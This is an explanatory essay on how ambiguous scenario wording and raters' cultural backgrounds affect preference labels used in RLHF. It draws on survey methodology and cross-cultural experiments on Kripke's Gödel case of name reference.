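# How wording and cultural background shape raters' judgements of ambiguous scenarios

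## From an ambiguous scenario to a preference label

A rater, or annotator, is someone who judges short texts, usually for pay. The text may describe an invented case, such as a driver who breaks a promise in order to help a stranger, or it may consist of a user's message to an AI system with two candidate replies. Either kind of text is a scenario (experimenters say "vignette"), and raters answer a probe question about it, such as whether the driver was to blame or which reply is better. Psychologists and philosophers use the answers to study how people think, and AI companies use them to train their systems. Both uses depend on raters having understood the scenario and the question in the same way. But when the wording is ambiguous, raters can read it differently without noticing that another reading was possible. If their readings tend to vary with their language or upbringing, people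 using the answers can mistake a difference in reading for a difference in values.

### Who the raters are and what they see

*Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) lists several kinds of labellers for AI training data, including crowdworkers on commercial platforms, experts such as doctors and lawyers, researchers with their graduate students, and AI models used in place of people. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular chat systems. A developer typically signs a contract with a vendor, agrees on detailed instructions and receives the labels in weekly batches. As of 2026, Lambert writes, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it, and the balance between human and AI labels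 in the latest models is unknown.

Research datasets are better documented than commercial ones. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India talked with a model and compared its responses, making a median of 67 comparisons each. The researchers told them to follow their own opinion and ignore any external rubric. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that companies instead instruct raters in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour, then filter or collapse the disagreements that remain. Raters in that position have to interpret the instructions as well as the material they are rating.

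The rater sees a conversation, two possible responses and a scale. Lambert describes an 8-point scale from early work at Anthropic, which ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Because the number of points was even, raters could not declare a tie. The developers then reduced the eight points to a binary signal for training. The resulting preference label, "response A is better than response B", does not record what the rater thought the user was asking.

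### From labels to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such labels to train a language model's behaviour. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good responses written by people. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score. The reward model is often a language model with its final layer replaced. Finally, developers adjust the original language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In reinforcement learning, the language model being adjusted is called a "policy", a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

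Liu and colleagues illustrate the labels with a case from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The rater preferred the longer answer. Taken literally, the question could also be answered with "yes", but hardly any reader would take it that way, so this ambiguity does not affect the label, as it would if raters interpreted the question differently.

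The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If A scores 1 point more than B, the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 per cent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101 and 100 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0. Developers fit the reward model by looking for the scores that make the collected labels most probable.

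The 73 per cent could mean that any one rater would pick A about 73 times in 100, or that 73 raters in 100 always pick A and the other 27 always pick B. The formula is the same for both. The score depends on the prompt and the response, with no term for what a rater took the prompt to mean. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain that the method therefore assumes that people have preferences about the responses, that the task captures them, and that pooling the labels recovers the true signal. They grant that this is reasonable when raters share an understanding of what they are evaluating, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views. Disagreement is then mostly random error. An ambiguous prompt removes the shared understanding, even if the other two conditions still hold.

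### Two raters with the same values

In one ambiguous prompt, a user writes, "My sister told her boss that she had made a mistake. Was she right to say it?" Response A praises the sister for owning up. Response B gives advice on how to correct a superior.

Two hypothetical raters, Ruth and Daniel, both think that people should admit their own errors, that employees may point out a manager's error if they do it tactfully, and that a reply should deal with what the user asked. Ruth thinks the sister made the mistake, so to her Response A fits and B is about a conversation that never happened. Daniel thinks the boss made the mistake, so to him B is useful and A congratulates the sister on confessing to something she did not do. Ruth therefore prefers A and Daniel prefers B. They would have swapped labels if each had started from the other's reading. A reward model trained on both labels learns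 a single score gap for the pair, which will not represent either rater's preference.

Matching labels are no more reliable as evidence of what raters believe. A third rater who believes that employees should never criticise a boss would still choose A, as Ruth did, if this rater also pictured a confession. Their labels would not reveal their disagreement about bosses.

*AmbiCoref* (Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar, 2023) tested sentences with the same structure by asking online workers whom a pronoun referred to. The workers came from four English-speaking countries and had all passed a qualifying round. The instructions gave the example "Chloe told Emma that she was sad. Who was sad?", with five options: definitely Chloe, probably Chloe, mostly ambiguous, probably Emma, definitely Emma. For sentences like "Emily told Jessica that she saw Brian", workers answered that the pronoun definitely or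 probably referred to Emily, the intended person, 83.2 per cent of the time. When the verb named a feeling that one person causes in another, as in "she bored Brian", workers were much less sure.

The sister sentence was not among them. "Had made a mistake" is closer to "saw" than to "bored", so most readers probably settle on the sister. But even for the sentences that Yuan and colleagues designed to be clear, about one answer in six did not match the intended reading. The user's follow-up, whether she was right to say it, also suits a risky criticism as well as a confession. Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same human data in *Correct-Detect* and found that workers gave the same answer 21.61 per cent of the time for clear sentences and 9.38 per cent for ambiguous ones. The figure for clear sentences is low partly because the scale counts "definitely Emily" and "probably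 Emily" as different answers. Merging them raises the workers' accuracy on clear sentences from about 51 to 77 per cent.

Those workers could also tick "mostly ambiguous". Ruth and Daniel have no such button.

### Four steps to an answer

Survey researchers faced this problem decades before anyone trained a chatbot. *Background Papers*, which Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues wrote for a project on cognitive science and surveys, divides answering a question into comprehension, recall, judgement and choosing a response. Its example is a person asked whether they have seen a doctor in the past two weeks. At comprehension, some people take "two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the one before, while others count back fourteen days. At recall, a person may merge two similar visits into one. At judgement, someone who remembers a visit but not its date must estimate when it happened, and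 people tend to judge emotional events as more recent than they were. When choosing a response, a person may leave out an embarrassing visit or, if unsure whether a telephone call counts, go by what the situation seems to demand.

Eckman and colleagues apply the same four steps to labelling, and errors can occur at each. For the sister's story, comprehension includes deciding who made the mistake. In the recall step, raters remember some or all of the instructions, along with whatever they know about offices and bosses. They then judge the replies by weighing honesty against tact, but some raters will have no settled view. If they answer anyway, survey researchers call the answer a non-attitude. Such a rater remembers a cliché or two and works out what it implies, but may rely on a different one next time. When choosing a response, a tired rater may accept the first reply that seems good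 enough and barely read the other.

A rater who misunderstands a user's question can still remember the instructions, weigh the considerations sensibly and click the intended button, but the label will apply to a question the user never asked. Raters may find such mistakes hard to notice because readers add details from their own background knowledge and, as Tourangeau and colleagues point out, do not sharply separate what a text implies from what it merely makes likely. When Thoreau borrows an axe and walks to Walden Pond, readers infer that he is going to build a house. If the borrower were Raskolnikov, the murderer in *Crime and Punishment*, they would infer a different purpose. Effortmark's *Book review* of a later and fuller treatment by Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski divides comprehension into attending to the question and instructions, representing the question's logical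 form, identifying what information it seeks and linking its key terms to concepts. Ruth and Daniel could disagree about the information sought as well as the pronoun, because a user who asks "was she right?" may want a verdict or advice on what the sister should do next.

Tourangeau and colleagues discuss the psychologist Duncan Luce's rule for how people choose a response. A person gives each option a value and picks it with a probability equal to its share of the total. With two options worth exp(r_A) and exp(r_B), this is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. Tourangeau and colleagues did not find the rule an intuitive account of how people answer surveys. More important for RLHF, the rule places chance in the final choice, so someone who evaluates the same options in the same way will still not always pick the same one. Ruth and Daniel differ three steps earlier, and they could disagree even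 if each of them always made the same choice.

The four steps are a simplification. People skip steps, and some choose an answer before the interviewer has finished the question. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) judged the model still productive but wanted to add accounts of how much effort people make and of the survey as a kind of conversation. The conversational account matters for raters because they have to guess what a user probably meant from words that could mean several things.

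### Four sources of ambiguity

A word can have two senses. In an example from Tourangeau and colleagues, "eggs" on a shopping list may mean hen's eggs or chocolate Easter eggs. In the sister's story, "right" can mean morally right or merely wise. A confession that leads to the sister losing her job might be morally right but unwise.

A pronoun such as "she" can have an unclear referent. Sentence structure can also be ambiguous. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". The grammar allows a talking cage, and readers rule it out only because they know that cages can't talk. The reference of a proper name can be unclear too. The Gödel case is a philosophers' thought experiment about what a name refers to when the usual description of its bearer is false.

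The point of view can be unclear even after a reader has settled what every word and pronoun means. Suppose the sister thought the boss was at fault, but later turns out to have misread the accounts. She was right to speak given what she knew at the time, but perhaps not given what the user knows now. The prompt doesn't specify which standpoint the rater should take.

Last, information can be missing. The user does not mention how serious the mistake was, whether colleagues were listening, or what happens to people who speak up in that workplace. This is called underspecification, and it occurs in real preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined examples on which raters disagreed and found many where the two responses addressed different, equally valid interpretations of the prompt.

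These sources overlap, since one more sentence of context would also have shown who the pronoun referred to. They are still worth separating because they call for different remedies. Writing "that the boss had made a mistake" makes clear who made the mistake, but not how serious it was.

### Random error and systematic differences in reading

If Daniel had simply clicked the wrong button, he would probably choose differently the next day. If he habitually reads such pronouns as he did, he will give the same label again. The model of Chew and colleagues separates these cases. For rater i and item j, the label that the rater believes correct is

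μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

where μ_j stands for the interpretation that the population shares and δ_ij for this rater's stable departure from it. Three other influences then act on the recorded label: the difficulty of the item, the rater's general tendencies and momentary slips such as those from fatigue. Chew and colleagues illustrate the stable departure with "You're being ridiculous", which one imaginary rater marks as offensive every time and another never does. With "Oh, that's just perfect", by contrast, both raters change their answers from one occasion to the next, because without context nobody can tell whether the speaker is being sarcastic.

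The researchers tested the approach on 500 items. For each item, four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, then reviewed the answers two months later. The odds of a label deviating from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items. Part of this association is built in, because the researchers measured ambiguity from the pattern of the labels themselves. Four annotators are also too few to show how groups of people differ.

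More labels help when raters' mistakes are random, because slips that fall equally on both sides cancel out over a thousand labels. But if 60 per cent of readers picture a confession and 40 per cent a criticism, a thousand labels will only measure that split more precisely.

Linguistic ambiguity can also produce disagreement that varies with raters' group identities, as the taxonomy in *Beyond Consensus* (2026) explicitly allows. For example, *Language specific preferences in anaphor resolution* reports experiments with sentences like "The policeman met the postman before he went home." English and German readers prefer to interpret "he" as the subject, the policeman, whereas French readers clearly prefer the object, the postman. The paper favours an explanation based on what speakers of each language usually produce, rather than on readers' attitudes to either man. French has a common infinitive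 construction, *avant de rentrer chez lui*, for the case where the policeman goes home, so a reader who sees the longer form with a pronoun has some reason to think of the postman.

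## Cultural differences in judging what a name refers to

People disagree about whom a name like "Gödel" refers to when the only thing they have heard about its bearer is false, and they divide differently in the United States and in East Asia. The name seems to leave less to choose than the sentence about whether the policeman or the postman went home, because that sentence mentioned two men and "Gödel" is the name of one particular logician. The experiments ask whom a speaker is talking about, not whether anyone acted well, so different moral values are unlikely to explain the different answers.

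### Kripke's two cases

Philosophers have two main accounts of how a name comes to refer to someone. According to descriptivism, speakers attach a description to each name, and the name refers to whoever fits it best. If nobody fits, the name refers to nobody. According to the causal-historical view, which Saul Kripke made famous in *Naming and Necessity*, someone gives the name to a particular person, and others pick it up and pass it on. Speakers who learn the name through this chain refer to the original bearer, even if everything they believe about him is wrong.

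The two accounts usually pick out the same person. The man who was given the name Gödel also proved that arithmetic is incomplete, a famous result about the limits of formal proof. To separate the accounts, Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had done the work, that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript, and that the world credited Gödel. Suppose someone uses Gödel's name and knows nothing about him except that he is credited with the proof. A descriptivist has to conclude that the speaker is referring to Schmidt, because only Schmidt fits the description. Kripke thought this was plainly false ("We simply are not [referring to Schmidt]"), and nearly all philosophers agreed, including most of his opponents.

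*Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names* (van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with a milder, real example. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the inventor of the standard axioms of arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind devised them first. If the simple form of descriptivism were right, these people would be talking about Dedekind whenever they used the name "Peano".

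In Kripke's Jonah case, nobody fits the description. The biblical story may be a legend about a real man who was never swallowed by a fish and did none of the other things in it. If so, a descriptivist has to conclude that "Jonah" refers to nobody, whereas on the causal-historical view it still refers to the man.

Both arguments base a theory of how names work on a judgement about an invented case. The arguments are only as reliable as these judgements, and philosophers had mostly used their own.

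### The 2004 experiment

In *Semantics, cross-cultural style* (2004), Machery, Mallon and colleagues suspected that other people might judge these cases differently. The psychologist Richard Nisbett and his collaborators had reported broad differences in thinking between East Asians and Westerners, and related experiments suggested that East Asians classify things more by similarity and Westerners more by causes. A descriptivist looks for the person who matches a description, whereas Kripke's account traces a causal history. Machery and colleagues therefore expected more causal-historical answers from Westerners and more descriptivist answers from East Asians.

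The participants were undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey and the University of Hong Kong. After a demographic questionnaire and some exclusions, 31 Western and 41 Chinese students remained. Everyone read the scenarios in English, which the Hong Kong students spoke fluently. Each student judged two scenarios based on the Gödel case and two based on the Jonah case, and one scenario in each pair used Chinese names.

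In the scenario closest to Kripke's, John learned in college that Gödel proved the theorem and has heard nothing else about him. The reader learns that Schmidt did the work and Gödel took credit for it, and must then say whom John is talking about when he uses the name "Gödel". Option A, the descriptivist answer, is "the person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic". Option B, the causal-historical answer, is the man who obtained the manuscript and "claimed credit for the work". In the version with Chinese names, a Hong Kong high-school student called Ivy knows the astronomer Tsu Ch'ung Chih only as the man who determined the times of the solstices, but in the story he stole that discovery.

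Students got 1 point for each causal-historical answer and 0 for each descriptivist answer on the two Gödel scenarios, so scores could range from 0 to 2. The Western students averaged 1.13 and the Chinese students 0.63, or about 57 and 32 per cent of the maximum. *The Origin of Cross-Cultural Differences in Referential Intuitions* (Li, 2021) reports that 58 per cent of the Western students and 29 per cent of the Chinese students gave the causal-historical answer on John's scenario alone. A smaller pilot study, with 19 students in Charleston and 32 in Hong Kong, had produced averages of 1.42 and 0.65.

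Van Dongen and colleagues object that the main analysis by Machery and colleagues added up two-option answers and compared the averages with a t-test, which is meant for continuous measurements. The objection is fair, but it does not overturn the result, because Machery and colleagues also compared the groups on each Gödel scenario separately, using a test suited to two-option answers, and both differences were still statistically significant.

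The Jonah scenarios gave a different result. In one of them, German pupils learn that Attila was a merciless king who drove out the Romans and founded Germany. No such king existed. The legend grew from stories about Raditra, a gentle nobleman in what is now Poland, whose name and deeds were changed over centuries of retelling. Students had to decide whether a pupil who mentions Attila is talking about Raditra or about a fictional person. The Western students averaged 1.23 on the Jonah scenarios and the Chinese students 1.32, a difference that chance could easily account for.

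Machery and colleagues suggested that the answers may not mean much because the Jonah scenarios are long and complicated. Another possible explanation they gave is that students in both places wanted to interpret the speaker charitably, so they avoided answering that the pupil was talking about nobody real. If charity towards a speaker can decide answers about Attila, it might also influence answers about Gödel, and then neither set of answers would purely measure how people think names work.

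The students also disagreed a good deal within each group. Each of the 31 Western students scored 0, 1 or 2, and only one split produces their average of 1.13 and the reported standard deviation of 0.88. Fourteen students gave the causal-historical answer both times, seven gave one of each, and ten, about a third, disagreed with Kripke by giving the descriptivist answer both times. Machery and colleagues thought it possible that some individuals would answer differently on different occasions.

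Machery and colleagues concluded that philosophers should stop assuming that everyone shares their judgements about reference. They rejected the possible reply that only careful, trained judgements count as evidence, partly because years of selection and training may reinforce the judgements that philosophers already favour. They were more cautious about what had caused the difference between the two groups. They had not manipulated people's attention to causes, and they acknowledged that the groups might have interpreted the probe question differently.

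### How large the difference is

The 2004 samples were small and came from two universities. Van Dongen and colleagues later combined 13 studies, including the original, totalling 4,691 participants and 8,959 answers. The studies contained 61 probes, each a scenario and its question as used in one study. Most of the Western samples came from the United States and many of the East Asian samples from Hong Kong, though some studies recruited in Japan, Mongolia, mainland China or Europe.

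In the Gödel scenarios that kept the original design, 55 per cent of Westerners and 36 per cent of East Asians gave the causal-historical answer. The risk ratio, the Western proportion divided by the East Asian one, was 1.36. This differs from the 1.53 or so obtained by dividing 55 by 36 because van Dongen and colleagues estimated the ratio and the percentages in separate analyses. The ratio uses only probes that researchers gave to both groups, whereas the percentages can also draw on samples from one group.

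A gap of 19 percentage points between two populations is substantial, but it is little help in predicting an individual's answer. On these figures, two Westerners picked at random would give different answers about 50 per cent of the time, and a Westerner and an East Asian about 51 per cent of the time. It isn't certain that most Westerners agree with Kripke, since the confidence interval for the 55 per cent runs from 50 to 59.

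The risk ratio's 95 per cent confidence interval, 1.20 to 1.54, expresses uncertainty about the average effect and excludes 1, the value for no difference. The prediction interval, a range in which the result of a new study would probably fall, is wider (1.03 to 1.80) because the results of existing studies vary by more than sampling error would explain. If 36 per cent of the East Asians in a new study gave the causal-historical answer, the Western figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 65 per cent. When van Dongen and colleagues included every scenario and wording, the ratio fell to 1.18 and the prediction interval, 0.96 to 1.44, included 1.

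Florian Cova and a large team repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy, which uses experiments to test philosophers' claims about people's judgements. Their replication of the original 2004 study had 181 participants, with Dutch people as the Western group, and did not reproduce the cultural difference. Van Dongen and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that replication, were not surprised, given how much results vary between studies.

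Several of the people involved debated the failed replication in the comments on *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Edouard Machery called it an outlier because several independent groups had found the basic effect. Justin Sytsma, who had run follow-up experiments, pointed out that the original wording had already given inconsistent results among Americans. In three of his samples, about 40 per cent gave the causal-historical answer, compared with 57 per cent in 2004. Joshua Knobe, a philosopher and psychologist at Yale, concluded that there probably is a cultural difference but that this experiment, with its exact materials, might not be repeatable.

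The pooled ratio of 1.36 suggests a slightly more favourable view of the original materials, because it comes from probes that kept the original design. But it includes the 2004 data, and an average does not show that a single run of the experiment is reliable.

Van Dongen and colleagues tested whether features such as the language of the text, the phrasing of the question and the type of scenario explained the inconsistency. Together these accounted for roughly half of the variation in the Western results and almost two-thirds in the East Asian ones. But no single feature had a reliable effect in every analysis, and there were too few studies to draw firm conclusions about so many features. They found no sign that researchers had hidden negative results. The difference in answers is real, but none of the studies reported adequate evidence that its question was a valid and reliable measure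 of judgements about reference.

### Seven-year-olds and a dog race

If the difference came from what people learn at university, young children should not show it. Jincai Li and colleagues tested this in *What is in a name?* (2018) with a story that a seven-year-old can follow. A dog called Max wins the Super Dog Race but gets so excited that he runs to the North Pole. Another dog, Pickles, comes second. The announcer mistakenly tells the newspapers that Pickles won, and nobody learns anything else about Pickles. Years later, a girl called Emily tells her father that Pickles was the dog that won.

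Participants judged whether Emily's statement was true. Those who take "Pickles" to mean the dog with that name should answer no, because that dog lost. The researchers counted this as the causal-historical answer. Participants who think the name refers to whichever dog fits Emily's description should answer yes, because that dog won. Her brother Tom says that a third dog, Blaze, won the race. His statement is false on either account, so the researchers used it to check whether participants could follow the story.

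The participants were 40 American and 30 Chinese children, with an average age of just over seven, and 47 adults in each country. Here are their results beside the earlier ones, as percentages of causal-historical answers:

| Participants | Western | East Asian |
|---|---|---|
| Students, John's scenario (Machery and colleagues) | 58 | 29 |
| Pooled Gödel scenarios with the original design (van Dongen and colleagues) | 55 | 36 |
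| Seven-year-olds, two stories (Li and colleagues) | 60 | 37 |
| Adults, two stories (Li and colleagues) | 65 | 48 |
| Adults, four new stories (Li and colleagues) | 90 | 34 |

The gap between the countries was about as large among children as among adults. American and Chinese seven-year-olds answered differently, which does not fit the idea that all children start out as descriptivists and Western schooling changes some of them. The results do not fit a shared causal-historical starting point either. The difference is present by age seven, but its cause could still be something children learn, such as a habit of conversation or a feature of their language.

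The researchers used the four new stories to test whether Chinese and American participants disagreed about the word "won" rather than about the name. Chinese participants might take the winner of a race to be the dog that the judge declares the winner. The new stories therefore used acts that don't depend on an official decision, such as baking a cake or writing a book, and the gap between the two groups became larger.

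Politeness was another possible explanation, since Chinese participants might be more reluctant to contradict Emily. But they rejected plainly false statements like Tom's about as readily as the Americans did. Li and colleagues conclude that politeness cannot be the whole explanation, though it could still sway someone who sees that both answers are defensible. They also considered whether Chinese participants more often judge the statement from Emily's point of view, which would mean the two groups were partly answering different questions.

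Many participants in both countries gave answers of both kinds. Some Chinese participants gave only causal-historical answers and some Americans gave only descriptivist ones, so Li and colleagues warn against treating either population as committed to one theory. An answer also does not establish which theory a person holds. A descriptivist could reject Emily's statement by using the description that an all-knowing observer would attach to Pickles, "the dog that came second". Someone who accepts the statement could hold a causal theory in which a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it.

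A replication by Islam and Baggio (2020) points the same way. FORRT's *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists its outcome as mixed. Islam and Baggio reproduced the 2004 results but found that people who did not answer as Kripke would did not consistently answer as descriptivists either. It is therefore safer to use "causal-historical answer" and "descriptivist answer" as names for response options than as descriptions of what people believe about language.

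Psychologists outside this debate have also used the task. Cao, Carstensen and colleagues (2022) included it in *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks*, a wider comparison of the two countries. Li (2023), in *Cross-cultural variation and perspectivalism*, cites this work as an independent replication and calls the cultural effect strong and robust, but adds that the effect has so far appeared only with Gödel-style scenarios.

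### Outside the Gödel case

That restriction is important because a general difference in how people understand names should also appear in other stories about names. Van Dongen and colleagues tested this by analysing only the scenarios not based on the Gödel case, most of which were Jonah cases. They report a risk ratio of 0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.20. These figures are evidently logarithms, since a ratio of two proportions cannot be negative. The ratio itself is about 1.08, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.22, so the analysis found no clear difference between the groups.

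More recent work with Mandarin speakers supports the same conclusion on a larger scale. Five online replications with over 2,000 participants covered the Gödel case, the Jonah case and Twin Earth, Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet where the liquid people call "water" has a different chemical composition from ours. The figures for English speakers came from earlier studies, so the comparison is less well controlled than if the groups had been tested together. The Gödel case produced a robust cultural difference, but the Jonah and Twin Earth cases did not do so consistently.

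The Mandarin studies also included made-up words for tools and games, and both Chinese and English speakers responded to these much as they did to names and to words for natural substances. This is a problem for using such scenarios to test theories of reference. A game seems to be defined by the rules people play by, regardless of who invented it or what they called it. If people even so respond to an invented word for a game much as they do to "Gödel", something about the format of the story may be shaping both responses.

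The evidence supports only the claim that Chinese and American participants split differently over one kind of story, in which a speaker has a single false belief about a person. The Gödel results don't show that Chinese raters generally interpret names by description. A developer would have to test any other ambiguous prompt to find out whether it also divides the two groups differently.

### Judgements about knowledge and the dispute over stability

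Research on knowledge shows why such judgements need testing. Suppose a woman looks at a clock at noon and believes the time it shows. She has good reason to trust the clock, but it has stopped and only happens to show the correct time. Most philosophers say she does not know that it is noon, because she is right only by luck. They call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported cultural differences in judgements about knowledge, including Gettier cases. Their result encouraged Machery and colleagues to look for a similar difference with names.

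The cultural difference in judgements of Gettier cases did not hold up. Machery and other researchers later argued in *Gettier Across Cultures* that people in different cultures judge these cases in much the same way. Nisbett's research on styles of thinking had inspired both the 2001 and 2004 studies, but only the difference about names survived further testing. A plausible theory about how cultures think is evidently not enough to predict which scenarios they will judge differently.

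Knobe thinks philosophical intuitions are normally stable across groups. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (Knobe, 2019) cites 30 studies in which an unexpected pattern in one group also appeared in others. For example, if people in one country are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful, people elsewhere usually are too. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable* (Knobe, 2020) explains that people often feel drawn towards two opposite answers to a philosophical question, and that this tension tends to recur across groups and situations.

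Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, replied that Knobe had given a "radically misleading portrait" of the research, and cited a series of studies that had found significant differences between demographic groups. Machery had made a related complaint about the replication project's sample sizes. Cova's team chose samples large enough to detect effects as big as those in the original studies, but first reports tend to exaggerate effects, so the project could easily miss a smaller real difference. Machery calculated that another of the project's demographic studies, with 422 participants, had only about a 50 per cent chance of detecting a small effect. Jonathan Phillips, who had worked on the project, first put the figure at 83 per cent, then accepted that he had entered the total number of participants as the number in each group.

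In response, Knobe, in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, accepts that the studies in the reply contain statistically significant differences, but argues that they also show surprising robustness. The two findings are compatible. If harm raises the share of people who call a side effect intentional from 20 to 70 per cent in one country and from 30 to 85 per cent in another, the countries differ on both versions of the story, but harm has a large effect in both countries. Stich and Machery would emphasise the gaps between the countries, while Knobe would emphasise the effect they share.

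The argument does little to challenge the Gödel result, because Knobe accepts it. In the earlier comments he called Machery's record of replication an outlier among studies of demographic differences, and said the difference about names was clearly large enough to matter to philosophers. The result also fits his point about tension, since Li (2023) reports that some participants felt strongly pulled between the two answers and thought that Emily was right in one sense and wrong in another.

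Even if both groups feel the same tension between the two answers, their preference labels can differ if they resolve it differently. The causal-historical answer is chosen by 55 per cent of Westerners but only 36 per cent of East Asians, most of whom choose the descriptivist one. If one developer recruited only Western raters and another only East Asian raters, and both kept only the majority answer, they would record opposite labels for the same story.

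## Whether raters answered the question that was asked

Opposite labels show a disagreement about names only if both groups of raters understood the question the same way. Raters in 2004 had to say whom John was talking about. Option A, the descriptivist answer, was the real discoverer of the theorem, and option B, the causal-historical answer, was the thief. But a rater may choose A for reasons unrelated to descriptivism. Critics have traced problems to the phrase "talking about", the word "really" and, in Japanese, the lack of a word for "the".

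### What John means and what the name means

Kripke himself drew the distinction behind the oldest objection. Two men see Smith raking leaves in the distance and mistake him for Jones. "What is Jones doing?" one asks. In their language, "Jones" stands for Jones, so he is the name's semantic reference. But in another sense the men are talking about Smith, the man they are watching, which makes him the speaker's reference. If someone asked whom they were talking about, either answer would be reasonable.

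The philosophers Kirk Ludwig and Max Deutsch pointed out that the Gödel question has the same problem. Kripke's argument concerns what the name refers to in John's language, but a rater might consider whom John has in mind. All John believes about Gödel is that he proved the theorem. A rater who imagines John remarking that Gödel must have studied hard could decide that John means whoever proved the theorem, and so choose A without disagreeing with Kripke about the name. If East Asian raters took the question this way more often than Western ones, the two groups would answer differently even if they agreed about how names work.

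Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich replied that the question is not ambiguous. They argued that whom a speaker has in mind depends on the occasion, and the story doesn't describe any occasion on which John speaks, so raters can only be judging the name itself. Heck tested this argument in *Speaker’s Reference, Semantic Reference, and Intuition* with another story that doesn't describe any particular remark. Ten-year-old Grace believes her neighbour Bob's tales about his career in professional baseball. Bob never played, but Lily, an elderly woman who lives in the same apartments and has never met Grace, did. Heck asked whether Grace, when she speaks of "the baseball player who lives at Laughing Pines" (the apartments), is talking about Bob or Lily. Taken literally, the phrase fits only Lily. Of 39 people, 38 answered Bob.

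Deutsch, who had raised the objection, then worked with Machery and Justin Sytsma on a new wording. They asked whom John is "actually talking about", regardless of whom he intends to be talking about. The answers hardly changed. Heck doubted that ordinary readers would understand the phrase as intended, and tried it on 43 first-year students. The students read a story in which Alex and Toni see someone skimming the pool next door and take him for their neighbour Smith, but he is Jones, whom Smith has hired. If the phrase made readers think about what "Smith" means in the language, they should have answered that Alex was actually talking about Smith. Twenty-three of the 43 chose Jones, and a few students thought it was a trick question.

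Machery, Sytsma and Deutsch also changed the story but kept the question the same. In the new version, John, revising for an exam, tells his roommate that Gödel probably got a huge number of awards from mathematical societies. Only the thief could have collected awards, because Schmidt was dead. The researchers reasoned that anyone thinking about John's intentions would now choose B, and that anyone who still chose A must be judging what the name refers to. Among the Americans, 74 per cent chose B, compared with 56 per cent of the Chinese participants, so a gap of 18 points remained.

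Heck replies that John has more than one intention. John believes that a single man proved the theorem, published it and won the prizes, so he means to talk about the man who proved it just as much as the man who won the prizes. A rater who is thinking about John's intentions could pick either man. Heck even allows that every rater in these experiments may have been answering a question about John's intentions, and that they focused on different intentions.

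Heck's tests were small and informal, and Li would find the baseball result more convincing if it came from a controlled experiment. Grace knows Bob, and Alex can see Jones, whereas John knows Gödel only from a lecture, so a reader may more readily think of the person the speaker has in mind in Heck's stories than in the Gödel story. The tests do show that people can take "talking about", and even "actually talking about", to concern the speaker, but not how many raters did so in the Gödel case, or that East Asians did so more often.

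The experiments in Norway and Bangladesh come closer to an answer. In *Kripkeans of the world, unite!* (2020), Farjana Islam and Giosuè Baggio tested 75 people in English and another 60 in their native languages. The answers that disagreed with Kripke's did not consistently fit descriptivism, but nearly everyone who gave one responded as you would expect of someone working out whom the speaker had in mind. Islam and Baggio conclude that the cultural variation is real but can be explained without two theories of names. Experiments on 135 people in Norway and Bangladesh can't settle what students in Hong Kong were thinking, but they are the most direct evidence that raters who choose the descriptivist answer may not be descriptivists.

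### John's beliefs or the reader's

A rater who thinks only about the name still has to decide whose beliefs to use when matching it to an option. The reader knows that Schmidt proved the theorem, but John does not. John believes that option A, "the person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic", describes Gödel. So a rater could agree with Kripke that John is talking about Gödel and then choose A, because John would describe Gödel that way and has never heard of the theft in option B.

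Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood tested this in 2011 by giving American raters four versions of the question. One version asked whom John *thinks* he is talking about. Another, meant to bring out the narrator's perspective, asked whom he is *actually* talking about. When some raters still seemed to be answering from John's side, Sytsma and Livengood wrote a clarified version. It asked whom "you" would take John to be talking about, added "unbeknownst to John" to option A, and described the man in option B as someone widely believed to have discovered the theorem. Li reports the percentages of causal-historical answers, first for separate groups of raters and then for one group who answered all four versions:

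| Version of the question | Separate groups | Same raters throughout |
|---|---|---|
| John's perspective | 22 | 31 |
| Original | 39 | 43 |
| Narrator's perspective | 57 | 57 |
| Clarified narrator's perspective | 74 | 74 |

The right-hand column is more informative, although it comes from only 35 people. Of these, 11 gave the causal-historical answer to the first version in the table and 26 gave it to the last, so at least 15 changed their answer. They were answering different questions, since it is hard to believe that they had changed their minds about how names refer.

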